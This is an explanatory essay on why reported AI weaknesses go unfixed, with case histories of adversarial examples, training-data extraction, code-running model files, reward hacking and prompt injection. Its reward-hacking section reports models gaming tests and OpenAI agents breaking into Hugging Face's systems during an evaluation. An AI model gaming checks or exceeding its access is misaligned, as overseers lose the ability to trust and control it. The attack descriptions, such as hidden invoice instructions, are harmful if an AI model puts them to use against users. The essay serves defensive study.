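# Why early technical warnings about AI vulnerabilities go unheeded

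## What is an early warning about an AI weakness, and when has it been heeded?

Artificial intelligence systems, like other software, contain weaknesses that their builders did not intend and often do not know about. University researchers, independent security testers, customers and the builders' own staff find many of these weaknesses, and some report them long before anyone is harmed. Companies fix some reported weaknesses within days and leave others for years. People who study accidents know this pattern from other fields. In *Early warnings, weak signals and learning from healthcare disasters*, the patient-safety researcher Carl Macrae (2014) writes that inquiries into healthcare disasters, such as the failures of care at Mid Staffordshire in England, often find many early signs that the responsible people "missed, misunderstood or discounted".

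An early warning is a specific, checkable report of a weakness, made before the weakness has caused serious harm or drawn a general response. A specific report names a system or kind of system, the conditions under which it goes wrong, and the result. A checkable report describes a test that another person can repeat and that could come out negative. For example, an engineer could check in an afternoon the claim that "if an email contains this sentence, the assistant forwards the user's inbox to a stranger in seven attempts out of ten." She could not test the claim that "criminals will turn AI against its users" or know when she had fixed the problem, though the claim may well be true and a government may want to plan for it. A theoretical paper is a less clear case when it argues that a whole class of systems must have some flaw that nobody has yet shown in a product. It counts as a warning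 if a reader can work out from it which experiment would expose the flaw.

Warnings concern two overlapping kinds of weakness, vulnerabilities and failure modes. A vulnerability is a weakness that someone can exploit to make a system do what its owner does not want. Some official definitions are slightly broader. CERT/CC, a center at Carnegie Mellon University that handles reports of software flaws, quotes several from the US standards agency NIST. One covers weaknesses that a threat source could exploit or "trigger", and another covers only those it could exploit. A failure mode is a recurring way in which a system goes wrong, with or without an attacker. One example that involves no attacker is reward hacking, in which a system scores well on a task by means its designers did not intend, as when a coding program that should make the tests pass deletes them. The distinction matters in practice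 because most software companies have a security team that takes reports of vulnerabilities, while a person who finds a failure mode with no attacker may have nobody obvious to report it to.

A company heeds a warning when it changes a design, a release, a rule or a budget in response. Acknowledging the warning does not count, nor does rewarding the person who found the weakness if the product stays the same.

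### From warning to response

Suppose a company sells an assistant that reads a business's incoming invoices and pays them. A graduate student finds that a hidden sentence in a false bill, in white type on a white page, can make the assistant pay it. The sentence says that the finance director has already approved the bill. This is a prompt injection, an attack in which a language model treats text in its data as an instruction. There are seven steps between the student's discovery and a repaired product, and the warning can fail at any of them.

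1. Someone notices. The student might have seen one odd payment, put it down to chance and gone back to her thesis.
2. She reports it. She may fear the company's lawyers, or she may think that a conference paper is report enough, when nobody at the company reads the conference's papers.
3. The right person receives the report. Her email lands in customer support, where a clerk replies with advice on resetting her password. Or it reaches the security desk, whose rules put misleading text out of scope, meaning that the company declines to treat that kind of flaw as a valid report.
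4. That person believes it. An engineer tries the trick once. Language models do not behave the same way every time, the assistant happens to reject the bill, and he concludes that she was mistaken.
5. He has the power and a reason to act. The assistant belongs to another team, which has promised a release in June. Or nobody knows of a fix that would leave the assistant able to read invoices at all.
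6. The company acts. Everyone agrees that it should, and the repair goes on next quarter's list, which is already long.
7. Someone checks the result. The engineers have blocked the student's exact sentence. The same sentence in French still works, and nobody tries French.

In real cases, a report can go through the middle steps several times, and an organization can fully believe a warning and then grow used to it, which the sociologist Diane Vaughan, in her work on NASA, called the normalization of deviance. The steps still help distinguish failures that look alike from outside. The student who hears nothing for a year can't tell whether the email was lost or the flaw has no remedy, and the two problems need quite different solutions.

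### How people report software flaws

For ordinary software, a long-standing procedure covers much of this path. CERT/CC's *CERT Guide to CVD* describes coordinated vulnerability disclosure as gathering information from finders, sharing it among the parties concerned, and telling the public about the flaw and its remedies. The center has done this work since 1988. Radical Notion's *What is coordinated vulnerability disclosure (CVD)?* gives the usual order as a private report to the vendor, then a fix, then publication. CERT/CC explains that publishing before a remedy exists can give attackers an advantage until the flaw is fixed. Immediate publication ("full disclosure") takes that risk, while permanent silence leaves users unaware of a danger they might have managed. A vendor that takes part publishes a disclosure policy stating which flaws outsiders may report, how, and with what protection.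 Its staff triage the reports, sorting them by urgency and deciding who handles each. OpenSSF's *Guide to implementing a coordinated vulnerability disclosure process for open source projects* adds a private place to develop the patch and an embargo list, which names those who may learn of the flaw before the public does. Some vendors also run a bug bounty, a program that pays outsiders for valid reports. CERT/CC's *Why This Guide* describes the process as repeatedly asking what to do with the information and whom else to tell, questions on which the parties often disagree.

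Machine learning makes the fixing step of this procedure harder. CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, credited disclosure norms with shortening, in many cases, the time between the discovery of a software flaw and its repair, but it expected less for machine learning. Training data, rather than a programmer's logic, shapes these systems, so engineers find it harder to say exactly where a flaw lies. A patch often closes the hole only in part, and it can be expensive or substantially reduce performance. Some vendors cannot or will not patch, and a system that adapts to each user may have a flaw that no other copy shares. CSET therefore wanted reports to focus on ways of limiting the damage, and to go to users as well as vendors, since users would have to make more of the security decisions themselves. In the early 2020s, before companies routinely connected language models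 to mailboxes and payment systems, CSET also judged that attacks on machine learning were brittle, failed often, and had disrupted little outside the laboratory.

### Signals and noise

Even when a procedure gets a report to the right person, that person may not pick it out or believe it. The classic study of this problem is Roberta Wohlstetter's *Pearl Harbor* (1962), on the Japanese attack of December 1941. American intelligence could read top-secret Japanese codes, and Washington could predict most of Japan's diplomatic moves, but the attack still found the fleet unprepared. Wohlstetter, a historian of intelligence, attributed this to the difficulty of separating signals from noise, rather than to the negligence or plot that some Americans suspected. Signals are the signs that point to a particular danger, and noise is the mass of signs that point nowhere or somewhere else. Anyone can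 recognize the signals after the event, but beforehand a signal is "obscure and pregnant with conflicting meanings", in a passage that the CIA's *Review Pearl Harbor* quotes. In Washington, the signals about Hawaii were competing with a vast number from the war in Europe. She concluded that the analysts had the relevant materials but were defeated by "a plethora of irrelevant ones".

Her account also includes problems other than noise, according to the same review: analysts gave more attention to signs that fitted what they already expected, no attack had followed earlier alerts, the Japanese worked hard at deception, and the government guarded the decoded messages so closely that very few people saw them. Secrecy can cause a similar problem with software flaws, because keeping an unrepaired flaw confidential hides it from attackers but also from colleagues who might have recognized its importance.

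In *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises*, Blum and Paté-Cornell (2016) reexamined Pearl Harbor using a model that updates the probability of each possible attack as evidence arrives. They found that the Japanese fleet's radio silence carried considerable information, which analysts at the time misread. They argued that even though the probability of each attack was low, the possible losses were large enough that such reasoning might have helped commanders. Noise therefore explains less of the failure, since part of it came from how analysts interpreted evidence they had already picked out.

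In his foreword to Wohlstetter's book, the economist Thomas Schelling lists ways that governments come to be surprised, including failures by the people who must decide as well as by analysts. SKMurphy's *Thomas Schelling on Strategic Surprise* (2018) reproduces part of the list. Governments can be surprised because everyone assumes somebody else is handling a danger, because a decision drags on while colleagues disagree, or because someone doesn't act until sure that action is needed, "which is usually too late". In the invoice company, the people who fail in these ways have read the student's email and may well believe it.

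### Acting on vague information

Igor Ansoff, a theorist of business strategy, also wanted managers to stop waiting until they were sure. In *Managing Strategic Surprise by Response to Weak Signals*, Ansoff (1975) began by observing that sudden changes had been catching large companies off guard since the early 1950s. Commentators had blamed a lack of modern forecasting and planning, but most of the firms caught off guard by the oil crisis of the 1970s had both.

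Ansoff measured the strength of a signal by how much the manager knows. In *Numbers, quantification, and the amplification of weak strategic signals*, Mankelwicz and Kitahara summarize his five levels: a bare sense of threat or opportunity; knowledge of its source; at least rough knowledge of the nature, size and timing of its effects; knowledge of the possible responses; and a reasonable forecast of the outcome. Signals at the two lowest levels are weak, meaning they are early and incomplete and become clear only later. An early warning about software usually starts at a higher level. The student with the invoice knows exactly what goes wrong, though she may not know how many customers it could hurt, when it could hurt them, or how to fix it.

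Ansoff proposed that planners start from the information they have, however poor, and ask which decisions it can already support, whereas conventional planning starts from a decision and looks for the information it needs. Arnold (1981), in *Strategische Unternehmensführung und das Konzept der "Schwachen Signale"*, describes a 1976 version of Ansoff's scheme. A firm can raise awareness, build flexibility or act directly on the threat, and it can direct each of these responses at its surroundings or at itself, which makes six options. The vaguer the information, the more modest the response. If the invoice company had heard only a rumor that hidden text can fool assistants, it could list which of its products read text from strangers before deciding whether the rumor was true. Once it knew the source of the trouble, it could add a switch that sends all payments to a human for approval. It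 would redesign the product only once it had the student's demonstration.

Arnold was not persuaded, and several of his objections apply to AI as much as to oil. He suggested that weak signals may be recognizable only in hindsight, which would make a system built on them a late-warning system. Recipients must already have some idea of the danger to tell a signal from noise. For the vaguest threats Ansoff recommends monitoring the environment, which Arnold called circular because it responds to signals by looking for signals. And managers who are constantly told to prepare for a crisis will come to see that state as normal and stop paying attention. Holopainen and Toivonen, in *Weak signals*, grant that the concept originally lacked an accurate definition, though they think later research has fixed much of this. The graded response holds up better against these objections than the idea of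 weak signals does. A company that has received a specific report doesn't have to guess which signals will matter, and it can still choose something between a full redesign and nothing. Many still choose nothing. According to *Building Hyper-Awareness*, by Shankar, Bettenmann and Giones (2023), many organizations scan for weak signals from outside, but most of them dismiss what they find as anomalies.

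### Right and wrong alarms

People are right to dismiss some anomalies. Signal detection theory, which engineers first developed for radar, sorts cases by whether the danger is real and whether anyone raises an alarm.

| | The danger is real | The danger is absent or too small to matter |
|---|---|---|
| **Somebody raises an alarm** | Correct alarm | False alarm |
| **Nobody raises an alarm** | Miss | Correct silence |

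The table also works for the company if "acts" replaces "raises an alarm". When a company ignores a warning that proves right, the researcher has raised a correct alarm and the company has missed. If the student's trick had been harmless, she would have raised a false alarm, and the company that ignored her would have been correctly silent. Almost nobody records that kind of outcome.

Acting on a false warning and ignoring a true one can both do harm. A letter from the dean of NYU Stern, the New York business school, gives the example of a firm whose partner suddenly behaves oddly. Breaking off relations without good cause removes the risk of a nasty surprise but may lose the firm a valuable partner, while ignoring the behavior keeps the partner but leaves the firm exposed. A software company faces much the same choice when it decides whether to withdraw a product after a report of a weakness.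 False alarms also cause alert fatigue, in which people respond less to warnings as warnings multiply and most prove unimportant.

### Lead time

Lead time is the interval between the first documented warning and the first serious harm or general remedy, and choosing those dates is hard. In the invented case, suppose a theoretical paper remarks in 2019 that language models cannot reliably tell instructions from data. The student writes to the company in 2021 and publishes in 2022. Thieves use the trick on a customer in 2024, and in 2026 the company starts requiring human approval for every payment. The lead time is two years from the student's publication to the theft, or seven from the 2019 paper to the remedy. A critic of the company will prefer the longer figure. The company may reply that the 2019 paper never mentioned invoices and that the count should start with the student's email,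 which makes three years to the theft.

The end date is just as hard to determine. Victims may hide a theft or never discover it, so the first known harm can come well after the first harm. People disagree about how large a loss must be to count as "serious", and a patch's author may consider it a remedy even though attackers can still exploit part of the weakness. If neither harm nor remedy has occurred, the interval is still open, and an average over finished cases alone leaves out some of the longest intervals. Requiring the warning to be "documented" at least excludes an engineer's recollection, years later, that everybody knew about the weakness.

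Arnold also objected that Ansoff's scheme needs managers to judge how long they have between the signal and the event. Ansoff gave no way to work that out in advance. The engineer who opened the student's email in 2021 could not have known that the theft would come three years later.

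## How long did well-documented warnings wait for a response?

Four weaknesses are better documented than most: inputs that fool a classifier, private text that a model memorizes, model files that run code when opened, and reward hacking. Researchers or developers described each one publicly, so the first warnings can be dated. The waits for a response ranged from about a year, for one Google product, to more than two decades.

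### Inputs that fool a classifier

Spam filters were among the first machine-learning systems whose opponents made money by beating them. A common kind in the early 2000s, the naive Bayes filter, learned from old mail how much more often each word appears in spam than in honest mail. It scored a new message $x$ by adding up the evidence from its words $x_1, \dots, x_n$:

$$\log\frac{P(\text{spam}\mid x)}{P(\text{honest}\mid x)}=\log\frac{P(\text{spam})}{P(\text{honest})}+\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\frac{P(x_i\mid\text{spam})}{P(x_i\mid\text{honest})}$$

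The filter blocks the message if the total passes a threshold. Because every word counts separately, a spammer can keep the sales pitch unchanged and add innocent words until the total falls below the threshold.

By August 2003, spammers were already trying to design messages that would get past spam filters. Paul Graham (2003) described such messages in *So Far, So Good*, though his own filter still caught more than 99.7% of spam. The following February, Slashdot's *Armoring Spam Against Anti-Spam Filters* (2004) described an experiment by John Graham-Cumming, who had written a spam filter. He sent himself one message 10,000 times with random words added to each copy, then used the copies that got through to train an "evil" filter that found the best words to add.

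*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, August 2004) modelled spam filtering as a game. The spammer looks for the cheapest set of changes that brings a message's score under the filter's threshold, and makes them only if they cost less than delivery is worth. In the experiments, a filter that adjusted its rule to account for this did much better than an ordinary one. Dalvi and colleagues assumed that each side knew the other's costs, which they conceded was unlikely in practice. The paper came too late to be an early warning about spam, since spammers were already beating filters and filter makers were patching them by hand. But it also pointed out that fraud detection, intrusion detection and web search had the same problem, and it was an early warning for the many later systems that would rely on learned classifiers.

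Nine years later, deep neural networks turned out to be open to the same kind of attack. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, took an image $x$ that a network $f$ classified correctly, picked a wrong label $l$, and searched for the smallest change $r$ to the pixels that would produce it:

$$\min \|r\|_2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad f(x+r)=l,\quad x+r\in[0,1]^m$$

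The last condition keeps all $m$ pixels within the range of a valid image. The researchers found a barely visible change that worked for every image they tried, on every network they studied. One network labeled a series of altered photographs "ostrich". On handwritten digits, random noise that made the images hardly readable still left about half the answers right, while calculated changes roughly a sixteenth as strong made every answer wrong. The team named these altered images adversarial examples. Many of them also fooled networks that had a different design or were trained on different data, so an attacker could practice on their own model.

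In *Wild Patterns*, Biggio and Roli (2017) objected that newcomers dated the whole subject from 2014 and kept rediscovering what spam and malware specialists already knew. Their examples include attacking a substitute when the real model is inaccessible, and improving an attack step by step along the gradient, the direction in which the classifier's score changes fastest. Biggio and Roli did some of the neglected work themselves, so they have a stake in who gets the credit, but the publication dates support their claim.

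The specialists had made mistakes of their own. In 2013 Šrndić and Laskov built a detector for malicious PDF files, attacked it, and got only 0.025% of their files past it. They attributed this to the detector's nonlinear mathematics. Biggio and Roli explain that the attack was too weak, and that gradient-based attacks later got past detectors of this type. An engineer who checks a warning with a weak attack can conclude in good faith that there is nothing to fix.

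Several of the people who discovered adversarial examples in 2013 worked at Google, so the company did not need an outside warning. A year later, *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014), also from Google, proposed adversarial training, which adds such inputs to the training data. This helped only in part. In February 2016, *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* described attacks on classifiers hosted by MetaMind, Amazon and Google, carried out without access to the models' internals. The researchers sent queries, trained a substitute model on the answers, and crafted inputs that fooled the substitute. MetaMind's model misclassified 84% of those inputs, Amazon's 96% and Google's 89%. The researchers had set up the models under their own account, so no customers were harmed, and they told all three companies.

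Tesla's case is more revealing because one team reported two different kinds of flaw to the company. Tencent Keen Security Lab's *Experimental Security Research of Tesla Autopilot* (2019) describes how the team broke into a car's driver-assistance system and steered with a gamepad. The team also put stickers on the road that made Autopilot misread the lane and steer into oncoming traffic's lane. The Register (2019) reported that the team had found the flaws in 2017 and 2018 and notified Tesla. According to MIT Technology Review, Tesla replied that it had fixed the steering flaw and that the sticker attack was unrealistic. The second claim had some basis, since Autopilot required a driver to watch the road. Still, Tesla fixed the flaw that an ordinary software patch could close and disputed the one that nobody could reliably patch.

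AI vulnerabilities still have no general remedy. In Harvard Magazine's *Understanding AI Vulnerabilities*, from about 2025, Yaron Singer of Cisco answers "no" when asked whether anyone can ever fully resolve them. Singer sells protection against such attacks and has a commercial reason to think so, but more than a decade of only partial defenses supports his answer. Language models now face a related problem, prompt injection.

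### Private text that a model memorizes

A language model learns to predict the next word or letter from large collections of text, some of it private. In *The Secret Sharer*, Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018) asked whether a model also memorizes individual secrets in that text well enough to reveal them, and devised a test that any developer could run.

The developer invents a random secret, or canary, such as "The random number is 281265017". She plants it in the training data and trains the model as usual. Then she compares how probable the model finds that sentence with how probable it finds the same sentence containing every other nine-digit number. If the model has learned nothing about the canary, the planted number could land anywhere in the ranking. Carlini and colleagues turned the rank into a score they named exposure, where $|\mathcal{R}|$ is the number of possible secrets:

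$$\text{exposure} = \log_2|\mathcal{R}| - \log_2(\text{rank})$$

With a billion possible numbers, exposure runs from 0 for the least likely to about 30 for the most likely. A score of 10 puts the canary in the top thousandth.

In the main result, researchers inserted a canary once into five megabytes of financial news and trained a small model on the text. The model then assigned the planted number a higher probability than any of the other billion candidates, giving it a rank of 1. In one such run, the true number was about 15 times as probable as the runner-up, which differed by a single digit. The model was too small to have stored the whole text. Memorization is usually attributed to training for too long, but this model had not been overtrained, and the standard techniques against overtraining made no useful difference.

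Carlini and colleagues then looked for secrets they had not planted. They trained models on the mail of individual employees of Enron, the bankrupt energy company whose emails a US regulator had released. Within hours, a search guided by the model's probabilities recovered three of the ten credit card and social security numbers they examined.

One defense did work. Differentially private training limits how far any one example can move the model and adds random noise to hide what remains. It made the canary impossible to extract, but training ran 10 to 100 times slower and the model predicted worse. The most accurate protected model had an error measure, or loss, about 10% higher than the unprotected one. Its protection seemed to work, but its noise was too slight to carry any meaningful mathematical guarantee. The strictest setting had a strong proof behind it, but raised loss from 1.17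 to 1.69.

Google acted on this within about a year. A 2019 revision of the paper reports a test of Smart Compose, a feature that suggests the ends of sentences in email and was trained on millions of users' messages. The model showed no sign of memorizing very rare canaries. Even a canary that the team inserted 10,000 times reached an exposure of only 10, far too low for anyone to extract it. The team could use these results to limit how much the model drew from any small group of users. This counts as heeding a warning, and some of the people who gave it worked at Google.

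As language models grew, they memorized more of their training data. In December 2020, a group that included Carlini, with help from OpenAI staff, showed that OpenAI's publicly released GPT-2 could reproduce more than 600 passages from its training data, including people's names and contact details. The work appeared at a security conference in 2021. In 2023, researchers found that asking ChatGPT to repeat a word such as "poem" forever could make it output training text. About $200 worth of queries yielded more than 10,000 distinct passages. The researchers told OpenAI at the end of August and published in late November. ChatGPT soon began refusing to repeat words endlessly, which blocked this method of extracting the text but did not remove the text from the model.

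The question then reached the courts through copyright. In November 2025 the High Court in London held that an image model that did not store Getty Images' photographs was not an infringing copy of them. A week later a court in Munich held that OpenAI's models contained song lyrics they had memorized and could repeat, and that this was a reproduction under German law. In January 2026 researchers reported recovering nearly all of a *Harry Potter* novel from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a commercial model, after getting around its safeguards. Copyright owners have lawyers and can recognize their own work, but a private person whose phone number is in a training set usually has no way to find out.

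### Model files that run code

Python, the language most machine-learning engineers use, has a built-in format named pickle for saving objects to disk. A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding an object, and those instructions can call functions. A trained model consists mostly of numbers, but someone can add an instruction to its pickle file that copies the user's passwords to a server, and a program that loads the model may carry out that instruction.

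Python's own developers warned in early 2003 that pickle was unsafe. They removed some of its safety checks and explained in a public design document that nobody had ever properly audited them, and that users were better off knowing the format was unsafe than trusting an unproven defense. PyTorch, which became one of the most popular machine-learning libraries, came out about 14 years later and still used pickle for its model files. This was convenient and did little harm while researchers mostly loaded files they had made themselves, but sites such as Hugging Face later made it normal to download models from strangers.

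In March 2021 the security firm Trail of Bits demonstrated how to hide code in PyTorch model files. That June, PyTorch's *[docs] Add pickle security warning to package docs* added a caution to the manual for one of the library's modules. In late 2022, PyTorch's *Add `weights_only` option to `torch.load`* introduced a safer way to load files, which accepts only a short list of harmless types, such as numbers, text, lists and PyTorch's own arrays, but left it off by default. In February 2024 the security company JFrog reported finding about a hundred malicious models on Hugging Face, at least one of which gave an outsider control of the computer that loaded it.

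PyTorch turned the safe mode on by default with version 2.6, on January 29, 2025. PyTorch (2025) called this both an important security improvement and a change that broke backward compatibility. A developer writing as mikaylagawarecki had announced the change in November 2024, in *BC-Breaking Change*, explaining that files of plain arrays would load as before but files that stored a whole model as a Python object would fail to load. Users with some other kinds of data would have to approve each type by hand. The notice also mentions a recent case in which an intern at ByteDance, TikTok's owner, had attacked the company's training runs, partly by planting code in saved models.

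Compatibility explains much of the delay. Only the minority who might open a malicious file were at risk, while a strict default would inconvenience many people who had done nothing risky, and they would blame PyTorch. So the developers made the change over several years. They first added an option, then a warning from version 2.4 onward, and finally made the safe mode the default. Even then, some users turned it off. gimdonghui's *Fix*, a March 2025 patch to a speech-synthesis program, kept old files loading by switching the protection off. In April 2026, ONNX Runtime's *Use weights_only for torch.load checkpoints* was still moving parts of a Microsoft project to the safe mode.

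The safe mode also had holes. GitHub's *PyTorch* (2025), an advisory from April 2025, reports that a researcher had run code through it on earlier versions of the library. A user who could not upgrade asked for help in the forum thread *Fix to make torch.load safer in Pytorch v2.1.2* and was told that the flaw matters only to people who load untrusted models, which they shouldn't do anyway. A separate advisory, GitLab's *PyTorch Vulnerable to Remote Code Execution via Untrusted Checkpoint Files*, describes a file that corrupts memory during safe loading and might run code that way. Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* likewise advises people to load models from sources they trust, but the company also lists what each pickle file tries to import and has worked on safetensors, a simpler format for storing weights. A file that holds only numbers is a better fix than a pickle file with safeguards,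 but it does not make the pickle files already in circulation any safer.

### Reward hacking

Engineers train many AI systems by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries things and receives a score, called the reward, for how well it does. In June 2016, Amodei, Olah and colleagues warned of reward hacking in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. A cleaning robot rewarded for seeing no mess, for example, might switch off its camera. They expected the problem to grow as AI agents became more complex and autonomous, and suggested that it had received little study because a system may need to be fairly sophisticated before it can game its reward dangerously.

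In December 2016, OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild*, by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, described a real example in which a program learned to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners. The game awards points for hitting targets along the course, and the researchers had assumed that the score would reflect how well the program raced. Instead, the program found a lagoon where the boat could circle and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. The boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but the program still scored 20% more than human players on average.

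Clark and Amodei called this harmless in a game but a sign of a wider problem, because people often cannot specify exactly what they want and settle for something they can measure. They suggested having programs imitate human players, learn from human feedback, or apply what they had learned from similar games, and warned that these methods might have their own flaws. By April 2020, DeepMind was using the boat as a standard example (DeepMind, 2020).

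Later theory gave engineers reason to doubt that wording a reward more carefully would be enough. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) call a measurable reward unhackable if raising a program's expected score on it can never lower its score on the true goal. They proved that if the program may behave in any way, including at random, this holds only when either the measurable reward or the true one gives every behavior the same score. A real training process reaches only some of those behaviors, so the theorem does not mean that every product will fail. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) lists further experiments, including one in which tests contradict coding agents' instructions, so the agents can pass only by breaking a rule.

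Reward hacking had reached products by February 2025, when Anthropic disclosed that its newly released Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes wrote code that passed particular tests without solving the general problem. The most serious known case came in July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems during an internal security evaluation. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, August 2026) identifies the agents' attempts to cheat by finding solutions online as a primary driver of the incident. It also reproduces the circling boat example and links to "this work from a decade ago".

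OpenAI wrote that it had in the meantime invested significantly in finding and patching reward hacks, and that the hacks had grown more complex as models became more capable. During training, one agent that was supposed to recreate a software package found an unknown flaw in the testing system and copied the original, which is close to what Amodei and colleagues had predicted. After the break-in, OpenAI expanded its use of graders that check how a model completed a task as well as whether it did. It also began requiring automated monitoring of its most capable models' written reasoning when they train or take tests with tools. Those changes came ten years after the first warning, and nobody has shown that they solve the problem.

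### Fixes, victims and messengers

Only the unsafe model files had a complete remedy in principle from the start, which was to store the numbers without any instructions. PyTorch kept using pickle, however, and switched to a restricted way of reading such files by default only 22 years after the warning from Python's developers. Developers could partly protect against memorization, but doing so slowed training and weakened the model. They could reduce adversarial examples and reward hacking but not eliminate them.

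The people who could act were rarely the ones most exposed. A poisoned file would harm whoever opened it, rather than PyTorch's developers. People whose phone numbers were leaked may never have been customers of the company that leaked them. A Tesla that followed the stickers would have endangered its passengers. OpenAI was harmed by its own models' cheating in 2026, when they also broke into its research systems, but so was Hugging Face, which had no say in how OpenAI trained the models.

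Lack of awareness explains little of the delay. Outsiders told Amazon, Google, MetaMind, Tesla and OpenAI directly, and in several other cases the warning came from the organization's own staff. Because a report that disappears into a support inbox leaves no datable record, this sample of well-documented cases probably understates how often warnings get lost.

The table counts open intervals to December 2026. It gives spam filters and image classifiers separate rows because their histories differ so much.

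| Weakness | First documented warning | First demonstration on a deployed or released system | First response from a vendor or developer | Position in 2026 | Lead time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam that evades filters | August 2003; formal theory August 2004 | Spammers beat working filters before August 2004 | Filter makers patched by hand before August 2004 | No permanent fix | None for the formal theory: attacks came first |
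| Adversarial images | December 2013 | February 2016, models hosted by three companies | December 2014, adversarial training at Google | Partial defenses | 2 years 2 months to the demonstration; 13 years without a general remedy |
| Memorized training data | February 2018 | December 2020, GPT-2; November 2023, ChatGPT | 2019, Google's tests of Smart Compose | Extraction still possible; courts differ on related copyright questions | 2 years 10 months to GPT-2; nearly 9 years without a general remedy |
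| Model files that run code | Early 2003 | March 2021, PyTorch files; malicious uploads reported February 2024 | June 2021, a caution in PyTorch's manual; optional safe mode late 2022 | Safe mode on by default since January 2025; some programs opt out | 22 years from Python's warning to the new default; about 8 from PyTorch's release |
| Reward hacking | June 2016 | By February 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | December 2016, OpenAI proposes research remedies | Closer monitoring at OpenAI; no general fix | 10 years 1 month to the Hugging Face break-in |

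## Why did companies ship products open to prompt injection after it was reported?

Preamble, a small AI security company, reported prompt injection to OpenAI on May 3, 2022, almost seven months before the release of ChatGPT. While testing GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI sold developers access to, its staff had found that a line of plain English in the user's input could override the instructions they had given the model. According to Preamble's *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3* (2022), OpenAI confirmed receipt 30 minutes after the first email, and Preamble sent more examples the next day. Preamble called the flaw "command injection" and did not publish it.

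The public learned of the flaw from Riley Goodside, a data scientist who posted his experiments with GPT-3 on Twitter. On September 11, he asked the model to translate into French a passage that contained an instruction to write a taunt instead. The model wrote the taunt, and did so again after Goodside added a warning that the passage might contain tricks. The next day, the programmer Simon Willison (2022) named the flaw in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* and pointed out that people were already building software on GPT-3. Later that week, a recruitment startup released a Twitter bot that used GPT-3 to answer posts about remote work. People hijacked it for fun, and one user got it to threaten to overthrow the president if he did not support remote work. Preamble released its correspondence with OpenAI on September 22.

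Preamble sells protection against these attacks and has filed for patents on a defense, so it gains from having been first. Selvi (2022), in *Exploring Prompt Injection Attacks*, written for the security firm NCC Group, also writes that Jon Cefalu of Preamble reported the flaw in May and Goodside made it public in September. But Selvi's source for the May report is Preamble's own page, so his account isn't independent confirmation. The emails, which Preamble reproduces as images, are better evidence, as is a technical paper that Preamble posted in September 2022 and Willison soon recommended to his readers. The emails establish that OpenAI received the report, but not what anyone there thought of it or whether anyone tried to fix the flaw.

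In these early examples the attacker typed directly to the model. In early 2023 Kai Greshake and colleagues described a more dangerous version, indirect prompt injection, in which the attacker hides instructions in a web page or email that someone else's assistant will read, as with the false invoice. That March, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2023) recommended the work in *Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Language Models* and reprinted its abstract, which noted that companies were already building language models into search engines and programming tools. Any developer could now read what the flaw was and how it would reach customers, but over the next three years companies still connected their assistants to mailboxes, files and web browsers.

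### Instructions and data in one stream

Willison compared the new flaw to SQL injection, one of the best-known weaknesses of websites. SQL is a language for giving commands to databases. A carelessly written program builds each command by pasting in whatever a visitor types, such as a username. A visitor who types a fragment of SQL instead of a name can make the database run it. Programmers can prevent this with parameterized queries, in which the program sends the database a command with a blank in it and sends the visitor's text separately. The database treats whatever goes in the blank as data, even if it looks like a command.

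A language model has no such blank. The developer's instructions, the user's request and the contents of any document reach it as one sequence of tokens, the short pieces of text that a model processes. From that sequence it calculates the probability of each possible next token:

$$P(t_{n+1}\mid t_1, t_2, \dots, t_n)$$

A language model reads its input as one sequence of tokens, and nothing in that sequence reliably records who wrote which part. A developer can mark a passage as data and train the model to give less weight to instructions inside it, but the mark is just more text, and the training only makes the model less likely to follow those instructions. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published this explanation in December 2025 in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by a technical director identified only as David C. He warns that security staff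 who assume the two flaws are alike will expect a fix that may never come. He prefers to call a language model an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program that an outsider tricks into using its special powers for them. Engineers can repair an ordinary one, but he argues that they can only limit the damage when the deputy is a language model.

Preamble's chief executive, Jeremy McHugh, argues in the company's *5 Years of Defending AI* (2026) that OpenAI made prompt injection possible in January 2022, when it released models trained to follow instructions. OpenAI said at the time that such models might be easier to misuse. Selvi's experiments suggest that McHugh's explanation is incomplete. Selvi also tested prompts that contained no instructions, only a pattern of examples for the model to continue, and could divert the model by adding his own examples. Training a model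 to follow instructions probably made attacks easier to write, but the weakness existed without it.

People proposed remedies within days of Goodside's posts, and others quickly defeated several of them. Goodside suggested putting the untrusted text in quotation marks with a fixed format, and another programmer got around it. Others wanted a second model to check for attacks, but the attacker's text can include instructions for the checker too. Willison hoped OpenAI would let developers submit instructions and data separately, as parameterized queries do. A reader told him that one GPT-3 model already accepted two separate inputs and was still vulnerable. By April 2023, Willison thought this kind of solution was extremely difficult, if not impossible, with existing models.

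Selvi was more hopeful. He suggested combining partial defenses, such as testing each input before use, limiting its length and checking that the output had the expected form, which he thought could together make a harmful attack nearly impossible. That may have been right for a program that expects a phone number and returns one word, but these defenses are much harder to apply to an assistant that has to read any document and write any reply.

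### Acting without a complete fix

The lack of a fix explains why OpenAI and its competitors kept selling models with the flaw, since they had no better model to sell. It doesn't explain as well why companies then built vulnerable products around those models, because they could limit the damage without fixing the flaw.

In December 2022 Selvi advised companies not yet using such models to wait for a secure one. ChatGPT had come out five days earlier, and few companies waited. In April 2023 Willison proposed splitting an assistant between two models, so that the one with access to tools never reads untrusted text. David C recommends that when a model reads something from an outsider, it should be able to do only what the company would let that outsider do. This rule came out of an online discussion between Willison and another programmer. Under it, an assistant reading a stranger's email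 couldn't open the company's files, whatever the email said. If a business can't accept the remaining risk, he adds, the task may not be suitable for a language model.

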